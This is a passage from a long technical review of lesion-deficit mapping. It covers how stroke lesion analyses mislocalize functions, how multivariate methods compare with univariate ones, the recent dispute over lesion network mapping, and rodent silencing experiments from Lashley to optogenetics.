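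The average error was 15.7 mm, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe of the brain. The errors followed the branches of the arteries rather than pointing in random directions. The estimated locations of cortical functions tended to shift into the deep white matter, and those of functions in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes shifted towards the middle cerebral artery.

Mah and colleagues next tested a more realistic model, in which an ability depended on a whole Brodmann area, one of the standard divisions of the cortex. They assigned patients the deficit with 90% probability if at least 20% of the area was damaged. Localization was no better, with an average error of 15.9 mm when measured from the centre of the cluster and 15.2 mm when measured from the most significant voxel.

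They also simulated a deficit that followed damage to either of two areas, one parietal and one frontal. The resulting lesion map centred on the superior temporal gyrus, which is in a different lobe from both. Studies of patients with neglect, a disorder in which people ignore half of space, had disagreed in the same way. Some implicated the parietal and frontal areas, and another implicated the superior temporal gyrus. The simulation shows that the superior temporal finding could be an artefact, but not that the parietal and frontal areas are the right answer.

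The figure of 15.7 mm overstates the problem in one respect. In the single-voxel simulations, the significant cluster always contained the true voxel, and its centre was displaced partly because the cluster was so large. Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, note that displacement depends strongly on cluster size. But their results also suggest that large clusters localize poorly. They simulated 384,780 analyses using the lesions of 959 patients, with spheres of 4.2 cubic centimetres as targets. In the voxel-by-voxel analyses that found any significant voxels, an average of 96% of those voxels lay outside the target, rising to 98.5% with a false discovery rate correction set at 5%. Most of the voxels outside the target were presumably not false positives in the statistical sense,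 since real strokes tend to damage them along with the target.

In a commentary on the 2014 study, Karnath and Smith called multivariate analysis, which considers many locations together, the "next step" for the field. Mah's co-author Nachev replied in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* (2014) that the commentary could mislead readers about the source of the problem, by making them think multivariate analysis mattered mainly to researchers who study networks of areas. Nachev argued that the error arises from the structure of lesions and affects functions with a single location too. Functional brain imaging also relies on voxel-by-voxel tests, but researchers have still found networks with it, because the changes in blood flow that it measures don't come in large, stereotyped patches.

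Nachev also rejected three simpler remedies. Grouping voxels into large regions, as Karnath and Smith had done, would only hide the errors inside the regions. More detailed test scores could not undo a bias that comes from the anatomy of the damage. Adjusting for total lesion size would make matters worse, because lesions that reach the cortex tend to be larger, so the adjustment would bias the results against the cortex. Later evidence mostly contradicts this last claim. Moore and colleagues found that adjusting for lesion size generally improved accuracy, although most of the error remained.

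Xu, Nachev and colleagues later used a thought experiment to separate the effect of distributed function from the effect of lesion structure. If a disease destroyed single voxels at random, voxel-by-voxel tests would eventually map any function correctly, even one that depended on several distant areas. Distributed function would make the tests less sensitive, so they might need many patients. If instead every function depended on a single voxel but the lesions came from real strokes, the structure of the lesions would bias the tests, and they would put functions in the wrong place however many patients took part.

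### One deficit, several lesion sites

Low sensitivity can still hide a region completely. *How distributed processing produces false negatives in voxel-based lesion-deficit analyses* (Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues, 2018) examined word-finding in 359 people, an average of five years after a left-hemisphere stroke. Each person named pictures aloud and in writing, and the analysis adjusted for lesion size and for problems with articulation, comprehension and handwriting. The map showed one region in the temporal lobe and another in the frontal lobe.

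They then removed everyone with more than 25% damage to either region and repeated the analysis on the remaining 127 people. This revealed a third region, in the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain. The first analysis had included all these people but missed the region, even at a much more lenient threshold. This was because 37 people in the full sample had trouble finding words even though their putamen was largely intact, mostly because of temporal or frontal damage. Including them weakened the association between putamen damage and the deficit.

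A researcher who can remove parts at will avoids this problem. In a chain like the one described earlier, removing each part in turn from the intact system reveals all of them. Patients with an intact putamen, however, have damage elsewhere, and many of them have the deficit because of it. This shrinks the difference between them and the patients with putamen damage.

The putamen result is fragile. Only 13 of the 127 people had damage there, only three of these had the deficit, and the effect disappeared when Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues left those three out. The original two regions also predicted less about individuals than their significance suggests:

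| Severe damage to | People | With the deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal region only | 68 | 18 (26%) |
| Temporal region only | 23 | 10 (43%) |
| Both regions | 71 | 48 (68%) |
| Neither region | 127 | 9 (7%) |

Severe here means damage to at least 75% of a region, and "neither" means damage to no more than 25% of either. Most people with severe damage to just one region could still name pictures, so word-finding is not a strict chain in which each region is necessary. The deficit occurred in 7% of people in the "neither" group. The rate was 19 percentage points higher with severe frontal damage alone, 36 points higher with severe temporal damage alone, and 61 points higher with severe damage to both, slightly more than the sum of the two separate increases. Taken at face value, this looks more like two independent contributions than like one region backing up the other. But the temporal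 group is small, and people with damage to both regions are likely to have larger lesions, so the extra impairment could come from damage outside these regions.

No patient in the sample had a lesion confined to one of the three mapped regions. Among patients whose lesions affected the temporal region but neither of the other two, everyone with the deficit had a lesion larger than 40 cubic centimetres. Among patients with putamen damage, the smallest lesion that accompanied the deficit was 20 cubic centimetres. The data therefore cannot show whether damage to any one of the three regions alone is enough to cause the deficit.

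### Fitting every location at once

Multivariate methods fit one model to damage across the whole brain. In the earlier example, no method could have told B apart from the critical area, because B was damaged in exactly the patients who had damage to A1 or A2. Suppose that a twenty-first patient has damage to B alone and no deficit. Voxel-by-voxel tests still favour B, with a $p$ of about 0.00003 against 0.012 for A1. But consider a model that predicts the deficit from all three locations,

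$$\text{deficit} = w_1 A_1 + w_2 A_2 + w_B B + c .$$

Fitting the patients with strokes elsewhere requires $c = 0$, and fitting the new patient requires $w_B = 0$. The only perfect fit gives A1 and A2 a weight of 1 each, which is correct, but this result depends entirely on the one new patient.

Support vector regression extends this idea to thousands of voxels. It learns to predict patients' scores from their lesions and gives each voxel a weight, with limits on the model's complexity to keep it from memorizing the scores. The weights have no natural scale, so researchers refit the model to shuffled scores to see how large a weight chance would produce, as in *Post-stroke sensory hypersensitivity*. Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping*, caution that a significant weight shows only that the voxel contributes to the model's predictions, and doesn't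 directly test whether the voxel is associated with the deficit. When Mah and colleagues applied a related method, a support vector classifier, to their simulation of neglect, the largest weights fell in the two correct areas.

Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, a game-theoretic alternative, estimates each region's Shapley value. This requires performance scores for many combinations of damage that no patient has. Researchers therefore train a model on the lesions patients do have and use it to predict performance for the missing combinations. The resulting Shapley values describe the brain only to the extent that these predictions are correct.

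In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) compared two univariate and two multivariate methods on the same 581 strokes as Mah and colleagues. The univariate methods were a standard lesion-symptom test and a simple correlation between damage and performance. The multivariate methods were Shapley analysis and pattern prediction, which measures how much worse a trained model predicts performance without information about one area. They divided the brain into 41 Brodmann areas, chose one or two as the true basis of an invented ability, and checked which areas each method identified. The table gives the percentage of the total inferred contribution that each method assigned to wrong areas.

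| What the ability needs | Lesion-symptom test | Correlation | Pattern prediction | Shapley analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing | 88 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| One area, graded | 87 | 91 | 2 | 7 |
| Both of two areas | 86 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Either of two areas | 86 | 91 | 1 | 12 |
| Either of two areas, 10% noise | 86 | 89 | 95 | 23 |
| Either of two areas, 50% noise | 86 | 90 | 96 | 53 |

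Without noise, the multivariate methods were clearly better. In the simplest case they classified all 41 areas correctly, while the lesion-symptom test got 48% right and the correlation 33%. Adjusting for lesion size reduced the lesion-symptom test's error from 88% to 26% in the all-or-nothing case, but only from 87% to 83% in the graded one. When two areas each contributed in proportion to how much of them was intact, the multivariate methods classified only 52% to 64% of areas correctly, though they assigned little weight to the wrong ones.

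The rows with noise are much less favourable, and they matter most for an ability with a backup. Pattern prediction did as badly as the univariate methods, and more than half of the Shapley contributions went to the wrong areas at the higher noise level. Zavaglia and colleagues also report 100% accuracy for pattern prediction in the same two conditions, which makes these figures hard to interpret. Still, the figures don't support the general conclusion that the multivariate methods are reliable.

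The simulation also gave every method the correct boundaries. The simulated abilities depended on whole Brodmann areas, and the methods analysed the same areas, so errors within an area could not appear. Nachev, also an author of the 2024 comparison, had raised this objection to Karnath and Smith's regions ten years earlier.

### Comparisons without a clear winner

Other comparisons have been less favourable to multivariate methods. *An empirical comparison of univariate versus multivariate methods* (Ivanova, Herron and Dronkers, 2021) tested five univariate and eight multivariate methods on simulated and real data and, by Zavaglia and colleagues' account, found neither kind clearly superior. Moore and colleagues describe an earlier study by Christoph Sperber and others in which multivariate maps were displaced about as far as univariate ones. Each study found either that more patients made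 the maps more accurate or that multivariate maps needed at least a hundred patients to be accurate at all.

In their own matched comparison, Moore and colleagues found a trade-off between univariate tests and a multivariate method that looked for a small set of voxels whose combined damage best predicted the scores. The multivariate method produced a significant result in 63% of analyses, compared with 80% for the univariate tests. Its significant results overlapped the true target less often (44% against 53%), and it covered less of the target (15% against 24%). It included somewhat fewer wrong voxels, but these still made up 94% of its maps, compared with 98.5% for the univariate tests. They recommend choosing a method according to whether missing a region or including a wrong one would be worse, or using both kinds together.

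Larger datasets may favour the multivariate side. Pombo and colleagues used 5,500 scans and invented deficits based on 16 networks drawn from functional imaging. They scored each map by the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|M \cap T|}{|M| + |T|},$$

where $M$ is the set of voxels on the map and $T$ the true set, so that 1 is a perfect match. All the multivariate methods beat voxel-by-voxel testing at every sample size when the deficit was simply present or absent. With 5,000 scans, support vector regression scored 0.58 and a new neural network that also learned the typical shapes of lesions scored 0.72. Moore and colleagues' multivariate maps averaged only 0.07, but they had far fewer patients and much smaller targets, and small targets are harder to match.

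Methods that perform well on simulated deficits may not do so on real ones. In *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, a commentary on Zavaglia and colleagues' comparison, Sperber and Umarova (2024) repeatedly analysed random groups of 120 patients drawn from a sample of 180 with stroke. They used lasso regression, which sets most weights to zero and so favours explanations with few regions. When they simulated a deficit from damage to one region, the method found that region almost every time and hardly any others. But the regions it found changed drastically from one group to the next when they used the patients' actual scores for selective attention and for visuoconstructive ability, such as copying a figure.

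The sample may have been too small, or these abilities may depend on too many regions for a short list to describe. Sperber and Umarova also suspect a third cause, the strong correlation between damage to different places. A few dozen underlying patterns almost completely describe the lesion status of more than 900,000 voxels. If damage to one location causes a deficit, damage to any location that usually goes with it will predict the deficit nearly as well, so a model can swap one for the other with little loss of accuracy. Fitting all the locations at once doesn't remove this ambiguity. Not everyone accepts that the problem calls for a different kind of method, and one conference paper is titled *Multivariate analysis is sufficient for lesion-behaviour mapping*. But even Mah and colleagues acknowledged that no analysis can separate two explanations that fit the available patients equally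 well.

### The missing motor cortex

Lesion analysis can be checked against real movement deficits, because the anatomy of movement is unusually well known from other evidence. In *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley analysis to 272 patients six months after a stroke. They divided the brain into 150 regions, including white-matter tracts, and looked for those that contributed to movement of the left arm and leg. They started with all the regions and repeatedly discarded those that contributed least, until the discarded regions as a group no longer made a significant contribution.

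Three regions remained, all connections in the right hemisphere: the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract, and a tract that links the cortex to the cerebellum. The first two are well-established motor pathways, which is encouraging. The third is less certain, and Toba and colleagues acknowledge that it may appear only because strokes tend to damage it together with the others. The model that filled in the missing combinations predicted 95% of patients correctly, compared with 80% for shuffled scores. But only 30 of the 272 patients had a left-sided deficit, so predicting that everyone was normal would have been right 89% of the time.

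The primary motor cortex, where many of the commands for movement originate, was not on the list. Toba and colleagues don't take this to mean that it plays no part. Patients with damage confined to the motor cortex often recover within months if the pathways below it are intact, and any remaining difficulty with fine hand movements would not show up on the clinical scale. The sample was also small, with only ten patients who had lesions in the part of the brain that included the motor cortex. Moore and colleagues found that maps covered much more of a simulated target once over fifty patients had damage there.

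Testing patients soon after a stroke would catch deficits that later disappear, but it would not give researchers the combinations of damage they need. In 1861, Auburtin demanded patients with matching damage on both sides of the brain, and a test for backup between the hemispheres still requires them. Such patients are hard to find because a single stroke from a blocked artery almost always affects just one hemisphere.

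## Mapping deficits to connected networks

Patients with the same symptom sometimes have no damaged tissue in common. Amnesia can follow damage outside the hippocampus, and hemichorea (involuntary movements on one side of the body) can follow damage outside the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, according to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023). When lesions barely overlap, voxel-by-voxel tests have few patients with damage at any one voxel to compare with the rest.

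One possible explanation is that the damaged places all connect to the same network, and damage at any of them can disrupt it. In 2015, researchers including Aaron Boes and Michael Fox introduced lesion network mapping to look for such networks. By January 2026, more than 200 published studies and at least seven ongoing clinical trials relied on its maps, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*.

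### A connectome from healthy people

Lesion network mapping needs only the outline of each patient's lesion, not a measurement of the patient's own connections. The connections come from a connectome, a map of which parts of the brain are connected, which researchers build from scans of about a thousand healthy people at rest. Two places count as connected if their activity rises and falls together, even if no nerve fibre runs between them.

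To find the places connected to one lesion, researchers lay its outline over a healthy person's scan, average the activity inside the outline, and correlate that average with the activity at every other voxel. They repeat this for all the healthy people and use a t-test at each voxel to check whether the average correlation differs from zero. After doing the same for the lesion of every patient with the same symptom, they keep the voxels connected to most of the lesions, for example at least 75%. These voxels form the symptom's network. They can include places where no patient had damage, and some researchers have proposed such places as targets for brain stimulation.

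### The map as a sum of rows

In December 2024, the neuroscientist Martijn van den Heuvel began applying lesion network mapping to his own dataset and noticed that a published psychosis network looked much like the networks for addiction and depression. He, Libedinsky and colleagues traced the resemblance to the method's arithmetic in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (2026).

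Divide the brain into $R$ regions. Let $C$ be the connectome, an $R \times R$ matrix of the average correlation between each pair of regions in healthy people. Let $M$ have one row per patient, with a 1 in the column of the damaged region and zeros elsewhere. (If a lesion covers $k$ regions, each gets $1/k$.) Multiplying a patient's row by $C$ picks out the connections of the damaged region, and adding up the results for all patients gives the map:

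$$\text{LNM}_r = \sum_s (MC)_{sr} = \sum_j n_j\, C_{jr}, \qquad n_j = \sum_s M_{sj}.$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of lesions in region $j$. This version replaces the t-tests with averages and omits the optional thresholds, but on 100 real and 100 synthetic lesions, its maps still correlated at 0.96 on average with those from a standard toolbox. For 50 lesions, it reduced the computing time from at least ten hours to under ten seconds.

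Everything that a disorder contributes to the map is in the counts $n_j$, since $C$ stays the same. If the lesions are spread evenly, every $n_j$ equals the average count $\bar n$, and the map is $\bar n$ times the row sums of $C$. A region's row sum, called its degree, measures how strongly its activity follows that of the rest of the brain in healthy people, so it contains no information about the disorder. For uneven lesions, the map splits into two terms, where $d_r$ is the degree of region $r$:

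$$\text{LNM}_r = \bar n\, d_r + \sum_j (n_j - \bar n)\, C_{jr}.$$

The first term has the same shape for every disorder, so any difference between disorders has to come from the second.

Three regions are enough to see both terms at work. Suppose that region 1 is a hub, with strong connections to regions 2 and 3, which are almost unconnected to each other:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.7 & 0.6\\ 0.7 & 1 & 0.1\\ 0.6 & 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{row sums } (2.3,\ 1.8,\ 1.7).$$

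With one lesion in each region, $M$ is the identity matrix and the map is exactly the row sums. The table shows the maps for four invented disorders, each with four patients.

| Disorder | Lesions in regions 1, 2, 3 | Map at region 1 | Map at region 2 | Map at region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0, 4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Q | 0, 2, 2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| R | 1, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| S | 1, 1, 2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

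The hub has the highest value for Q, R and S, even though no patient with Q has damage there. A researcher who studied these disorders separately could report the same core region for all three. Only P, whose lesions are all in one place, has a different peak. But the maps contain some information about the individual disorders. Subtracting S from R gives 0.1, 0.9 and −0.9, which nearly cancels the hub's value and leaves large values only in the two regions where the lesion counts differ.

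A real connectome may have a thousand regions, and a typical study has only 20 to 25 lesions, so most rows of $C$ are not included in the sum. The map still approaches the row sums because the regions belong to a few large networks, and regions in the same network have similar rows. In 10,000 simulated runs, van den Heuvel and colleagues found that maps from ten scattered lesions correlated with degree at more than 0.44, and maps from 20 to 25 lesions at more than 0.62.

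### Similar maps, and maps from invented lesions

Published maps for quite different conditions look alike. The network for post-traumatic stress disorder correlates at 0.73 with the one for cognitive decline during brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and the networks for amnesia and psychosis correlate at 0.80. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also reanalysed 102 maps from 72 studies and found a significant trace of degree in 78 of the maps. Some regions, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, appeared in up to 74% of the maps.

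On average, the maps were less similar than these examples suggest, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The mean squared correlation is therefore $0.40^2 + 0.25^2 \approx 0.22$, so one map accounts on average for about a fifth of the variation in another. That is a lot for unrelated conditions, but The Transmitter's description of the maps as "nearly identical" fits only some pairs.

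Similarity alone also doesn't prove that the method is at fault, since several disorders might really involve the same network. The tests with invented lesions provide stronger evidence. For disrupted agency, in which people lose the sense of controlling their own actions, van den Heuvel and colleagues moved the lesions to random places a thousand times. The new maps typically correlated with the original at 0.75 or 0.84, depending on the method of randomization. For addiction, a hundred lesions from patients with a mixture of other symptoms produced a map that correlated with the original at 0.93.

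They also kept the real lesions and scrambled the connectome, so that each region kept the same number of connections but to different regions. The maps for neglect, addiction and disrupted agency still correlated with the originals at 0.66 to 0.75. If those maps mainly depended on which regions connect to which, scrambling the connections should have changed them much more.

Nine basic properties of the connectome, including degree and the layout of its main networks, also explained 93% of the variation in the maps on average. Van den Heuvel and colleagues concluded that the maps contain no substantive information beyond these properties. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because a correct map could also be a combination of them. For example, if a visual disorder arises from the visual network, a perfect map of it would look like that network, and the nine properties would explain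 it well.

### Comparing one symptom's lesions with others

Shan Siddiqi, a Harvard psychiatrist and co-author of more than thirty papers that use the method, had similar doubts about the shared connectome in 2018. Siddiqi told Askham (2026, *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*) that repeated attempts to "break" the method had failed. After the critique appeared, Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their data with neuroimaging statisticians. In their preprint, *The methodological foundations of lesion network mapping remain sound*, they concluded that the findings were specific to each condition.

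Their main objection is that the critics left out specificity testing. Here, researchers compare the connections of lesions that cause a symptom with those of lesions that cause other symptoms, and keep only the voxels where the two groups differ. In the equation above, this comparison removes the shared degree term, just as subtracting S from R nearly removed the hub. Boes likewise said the drift towards the typical connectome was a known problem, and well-matched comparison groups were one way to deal with it.

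Van den Heuvel answered that no additional test can fix a method that draws every network from a single connectome. This seems too strong algebraically, because the second term does differ between disorders whose lesions lie in different places. But the paper's simulations of the test show a more specific problem. Among invented sets of lesions unrelated to any symptom, 64% passed the usual tests when the lesions overlapped only slightly (a Dice coefficient of 0.16), and 97% passed when the coefficient exceeded 0.25. A significant result may therefore mean only that the lesions cluster somewhere, as strokes do along arteries whether or not they cause the symptom.

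The shape of a map can still mislead after the degree term is gone. About 16% of the studies that van den Heuvel and colleagues reviewed correlate patients' connectivity maps with their symptom scores instead of averaging the maps. Standardized scores sum to zero, so degree cancels in the same way. Yet several published maps of this kind correlated at 0.77 to 0.89, ignoring sign, with the first principal component of $C$, the pattern that accounts for the most variation in the matrix. Almost any weighted sum of the rows tends to resemble that pattern, even if the weights are random. A map that looks like a well-known brain network is therefore weak evidence until researchers know how strong a map shuffled scores would produce.

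Some researchers think the common pattern may be meaningful. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, posted a preprint with colleagues in March 2026 reporting that symptom-based lesion maps for unrelated conditions also converge on a similar network. She told Askham that the critique stands but that the shared map may be interesting. Van den Heuvel agrees that the field should ask what it means. But the critique warns against treating the convergence as evidence that many disorders share a network, since replacing $C$ with a random matrix makes the maps converge on that matrix's properties instead.

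### What the map would look like by chance

To build a null model, researchers repeat the analysis many times on randomly placed lesions, then look for regions where the real map exceeds the random ones. Hubs face a higher threshold under this test because they are connected to most lesions, wherever those lesions are. A fixed threshold such as 75% is too lenient for hubs and too strict for poorly connected regions.

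Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, built a test similar to one that Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash had proposed. They moved each lesion to 10,000 random positions while preserving its size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions. A voxel passed their threshold only if none of the 10,000 random maps exceeded the real map there.

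| Lesions | Number | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Mainly the visual cortex and the visual relay in the thalamus |
| Amnesia | 43 | Hippocampus and parts of the cingulate cortex |
| Stuttering | 20 | Mainly the putamen |
| Migraine | 11 | Nothing |
| Mixed symptoms | 100 | Nothing |
| Synthetic | 100 | Nothing |

The two controls, mixed and synthetic lesions, gave the expected results. The stuttering result shows that a map can resemble others overall and still contain a specific finding. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had found that the stuttering map as a whole closely resembled the addiction and migraine maps, but its connections to the putamen were still stronger than chance placement would produce. They had also found the overlap between the migraine and psychosis networks hard to explain, and the null model supports the critique for migraine. The migraine data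 were eleven places where earlier studies had found reduced grey matter, rather than lesions in the usual sense.

The critics had tried null models too, with less encouraging results. Of the 78 maps for which they had lesion data, 70 did no better than maps from random synthetic lesions, even by a lenient standard, and 71 did no better than maps from shuffled real lesions. They also object to null models in principle, because random lesions always give similar maps and so the null distribution doesn't span a meaningful range of alternatives. That objection is hard to accept, because if random lesions nearly always give the same map, researchers know precisely what a real map has to exceed. The failure of about 90% of the maps is more serious. Cui and colleagues' successes don't contradict it, since visual deficits and amnesia have well-known anatomy and should be among the easiest cases.

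A network map therefore needs a null model as much as a focal one does. Voxel-by-voxel maps shift towards the arteries because of where strokes occur, and network maps shift towards hubs because of how the connectome is organized. Such bias can be harder to notice in a network map, because a network that includes the insula and the cingulate cortex seems plausible for almost any psychiatric condition.

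Random placement is still an imperfect baseline, because real lesions don't occur at random. Patients with the same kind of damage but without the symptom make a better control. *Mapping Lesion-Related Epilepsy to a Human Brain Network* (Schaper, Nordberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 76 patients who developed epilepsy after a stroke with 625 stroke patients who did not. Patients with a related symptom can also serve as a comparison group. Cui and colleagues compared patients unaware of their paralysis with patients unaware of their blindness. After they removed what the two groups' maps shared, what remained lay mostly in the motor and visual systems.

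Newer studies have begun to use these controls. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* (2026), which studies a network of physical symptoms, compares 21 relevant cases with 97 other lesions and with random locations of equal size. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* (November 2026) addresses the critique directly. It does not treat the similarity of whole maps as evidence of a depression-specific circuit, and it tests each region against randomly placed tissue loss on the same connectome.

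Predicting symptoms in new patients is a more direct test. A 2020 study found that lesion network mapping could not predict behavioural deficits after stroke, but Boes says his laboratory often finds that the method improves predictions. Even a map that predicts well would not establish the cause of a symptom, because the connectome consists of correlations. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, points out that the maps cannot show which part of a network produces the symptom, or whether a treatment should excite or suppress that part. Hirabayashi proposes treating the maps as lists of candidates and disrupting specific regions, cells and connections in animals to find which ones matter.

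## Silencing and damaging brain regions in animals

In animals, researchers can choose the location, size and timing of brain damage. The American psychologist Karl Lashley used this control to search for where the brain stores a memory. He began with a colleague, Shepherd Franz. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, Lashley trained white rats on a maze and another simple task, and Franz removed parts of their brains. A hungry rat makes fewer wrong turns each time it runs a maze with food at the end, so the number of errors is an objective measure of learning.

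Lashley damaged the cortex of some rats before training, to test learning, and of others after training, to test memory. By 1926, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, he was relating both to the total mass of the cerebrum. Rats that had lost more cortex made more errors, and the location of the loss seemed to make no difference. He concluded from such results that performance on a complex task depends on how much cortex is left (mass action) and that any tissue within a functional area can do that area's work (equipotentiality). In a 1929 comparison of different areas, equal amounts of damage appeared to slow learning equally, though Lashley later acknowledged that the experiment had involved few rats.

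In 1950, Lashley summarized 33 years of this work. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) says he concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, a narrower claim than that they are everywhere. Lashley himself, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, said the experiments had revealed a good deal about "what and where the memory trace is not".

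### Several ways through a maze

Critics, including the psychologist Walter Hunter, objected that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own movements, so a rat that loses one of these senses to a lesion can still use the others.

A small example shows how this could produce Lashley's results even if each sense had its own place. Suppose sight, touch and smell depend on three separate areas of cortex of equal size. A rat makes 10 errors with all three senses, 20 with any two, 50 with any one and 200 with none. Removing any one area adds 10 errors, which looks like equipotentiality. Removing two adds 40 and removing all three adds 190, which looks like mass action. A better test would be to train the rat in a dark maze without odours. Removing the touch area should then greatly increase errors, while removing the other two should have no effect.

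In 1943, Lashley removed the visual cortex of blind rats. This disrupted their maze habit even though they could not have been using sight, so he concluded that the area stored memories as well as serving vision. Later researchers attributed that conclusion to his imprecise lesions. The maze experiments don't establish that any memory lacks a location, because the rats could succeed in too many ways.

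### Recording and silencing in the same task

Lashley could not see which parts of the cortex were active while a rat ran. Researchers can now record activity and silence areas in the same task, to check whether the animal needs the areas that are active. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, did this with mice that turned a wheel with their front paws. Striped patches appeared on screens to the left and right. A mouse earned water by turning the wheel to bring the higher-contrast patch to the centre, or by holding still if there was no patch. It could fail by turning the wrong way or by not turning, so the task separates poor discrimination from a failure to act.

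Imaging with a fluorescent protein showed activity across the upper surface of the cortex. Activity began in the visual cortex about 47 milliseconds after a patch appeared and reached the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area, at about 98 milliseconds. If the mouse was going to move, activity then spread over nearly the whole surface on both sides before the wheel turned at about 229 milliseconds. A decoder could use activity in most areas to predict whether the mouse was about to move, but it could not predict the direction from any area. Similarly, in electrode recordings, about 20% of neurons in the primary somatosensory cortex and 15% in the primary motor cortex predicted movement, but at most 3% in any area predicted its direction.

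Zatka-Haas and colleagues then silenced 52 sites, one at a time, using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. A laser switched on inhibitory neurons, which quietened their neighbours. When the two patches had equal contrast, silencing the visual cortex reduced choices of the opposite side by 35%, and silencing the secondary motor cortex reduced them by 22%. The bias from silencing a site was proportional to how well a decoder could use that site's activity to detect a patch on the opposite side. The primary motor and somatosensory areas had the strongest movement signals, but silencing them did not change how often the mice moved, even at almost three times the laser power. Silencing the primary motor cortex did reduce the wheel's peak speed by 21%.

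Brief laser pulses showed when silencing each area affected performance. Pulses to the visual cortex impaired performance until 130 milliseconds after the patch appeared, and pulses to the secondary motor cortex impaired it between 52 and 174 milliseconds. Each period ended at about the time the area's neurons carried the most information about the patch. The difference in timing makes it unlikely that silencing the secondary motor cortex impaired performance by disturbing the visual cortex.

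The strongest evidence is a model that predicted the effects of silencing from recordings alone. Let $V_L$ and $V_R$ be the activity of the left and right visual cortex, and $M_L$ and $M_R$ that of the left and right secondary motor cortex. The log odds of turning left rather than holding still are

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{still})} = \alpha_L + v_c V_R + v_i V_L + m_c M_R + m_i M_L ,$$

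and the equation for turning right swaps the two sides. When Zatka-Haas and colleagues fitted the weights to the imaging data, $v_c$ was positive and $v_i$ negative, so each visual cortex favoured one choice and opposed the other. Both frontal weights were positive, so each frontal area favoured both choices, though one more than the other.

When a patch appears on the left, setting $V_R$ to zero makes a left turn less likely and removes the opposition to a right turn, so the mouse should turn the wrong way more often. Setting $M_R$ to zero instead makes both turns less likely, so the mouse should more often fail to move but not more often turn the wrong way. A further silencing experiment matched these predictions fairly well. Setting one area to zero in the model leaves the activity of the others unchanged, which is the locality assumption that Farah criticized. The model's success suggests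 that the assumption was adequate for this task.

In this experiment, lesioning did localize a function, and much of the widespread activity was unnecessary for choosing. But Zatka-Haas and colleagues acknowledge that silencing one site may trigger compensation elsewhere, or may be too small a disturbance to disrupt a movement signal spread over many areas. Only silencing several areas together would settle this. The 52 sites form 1,326 pairs, and each pair would come up about once in 1,800 trials if the laser trials were divided equally among them. The choice of direction may also happen below the cortex, where the laser did not reach. Earlier recordings in the same task had found neurons in the basal ganglia and midbrain that predicted this choice.

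Recordings alone would have given a different impression. In 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain areas as mice performed a similar wheel task. Activity related to the movement appeared almost everywhere, but most of those areas could be as unnecessary for the choice as the primary motor cortex was in the silencing experiment.

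### Areas that matter only in some conditions

A more complicated task can require more areas. Bech, Dard and colleagues (2026), in *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation*, trained mice to lick a spout when one of their whiskers was deflected, but only during a certain background noise. During a second noise, licking after a deflection earned nothing. A separate tone always signalled a reward. Trained mice licked after 84% of whisker deflections during the first noise and 32% during the second.

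Bech and colleagues silenced points on a one-millimetre grid over the left hemisphere. Silencing the whisker areas of the somatosensory cortex, or frontal areas that prepare movement, reduced licking after whisker deflections in both contexts. Silencing the retrosplenial cortex, near the midline at the back of the brain, or the somatosensory area for the tongue and jaw increased licking, but only in the unrewarded context. Silencing these two areas doesn't seem to trigger tongue movements directly, since it had little effect when there was no stimulus.

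If the experiment had used only the rewarded context, the retrosplenial cortex would have looked irrelevant. Imaging independently suggested that it mattered, because it was the first area on the cortical surface where the response to the whisker stimulus differed between contexts. Several areas mattered, but each had a different pattern of effects, unlike the interchangeable tissue that Lashley described.

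Accounting for movement can also narrow a widespread signal to fewer regions before any silencing. Esmaeili, Tamura and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid suppression and sustained activation of distinct cortical regions*, made mice wait one second between a whisker deflection and the signal to lick. Activity rose over most of the cortex during the wait, but it largely correlated with small anticipatory movements of the tongue and jaw. After the researchers accounted for these movements, sustained activity remained in one frontal area, and silencing that area impaired the later licking.

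The relevant part may also be a type of cell. In *Pyramidal cell types drive functionally distinct cortical activity patterns during decision-making*, Musall, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, during an auditory task. Every type they examined in the parietal cortex responded to the sound, but the neurons that project to structures below the cortex had the largest causal role. In the frontal cortex, accurate choices required all the types. Silencing a whole area would not reveal this difference.

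### A decision area that monkeys seemed not to need

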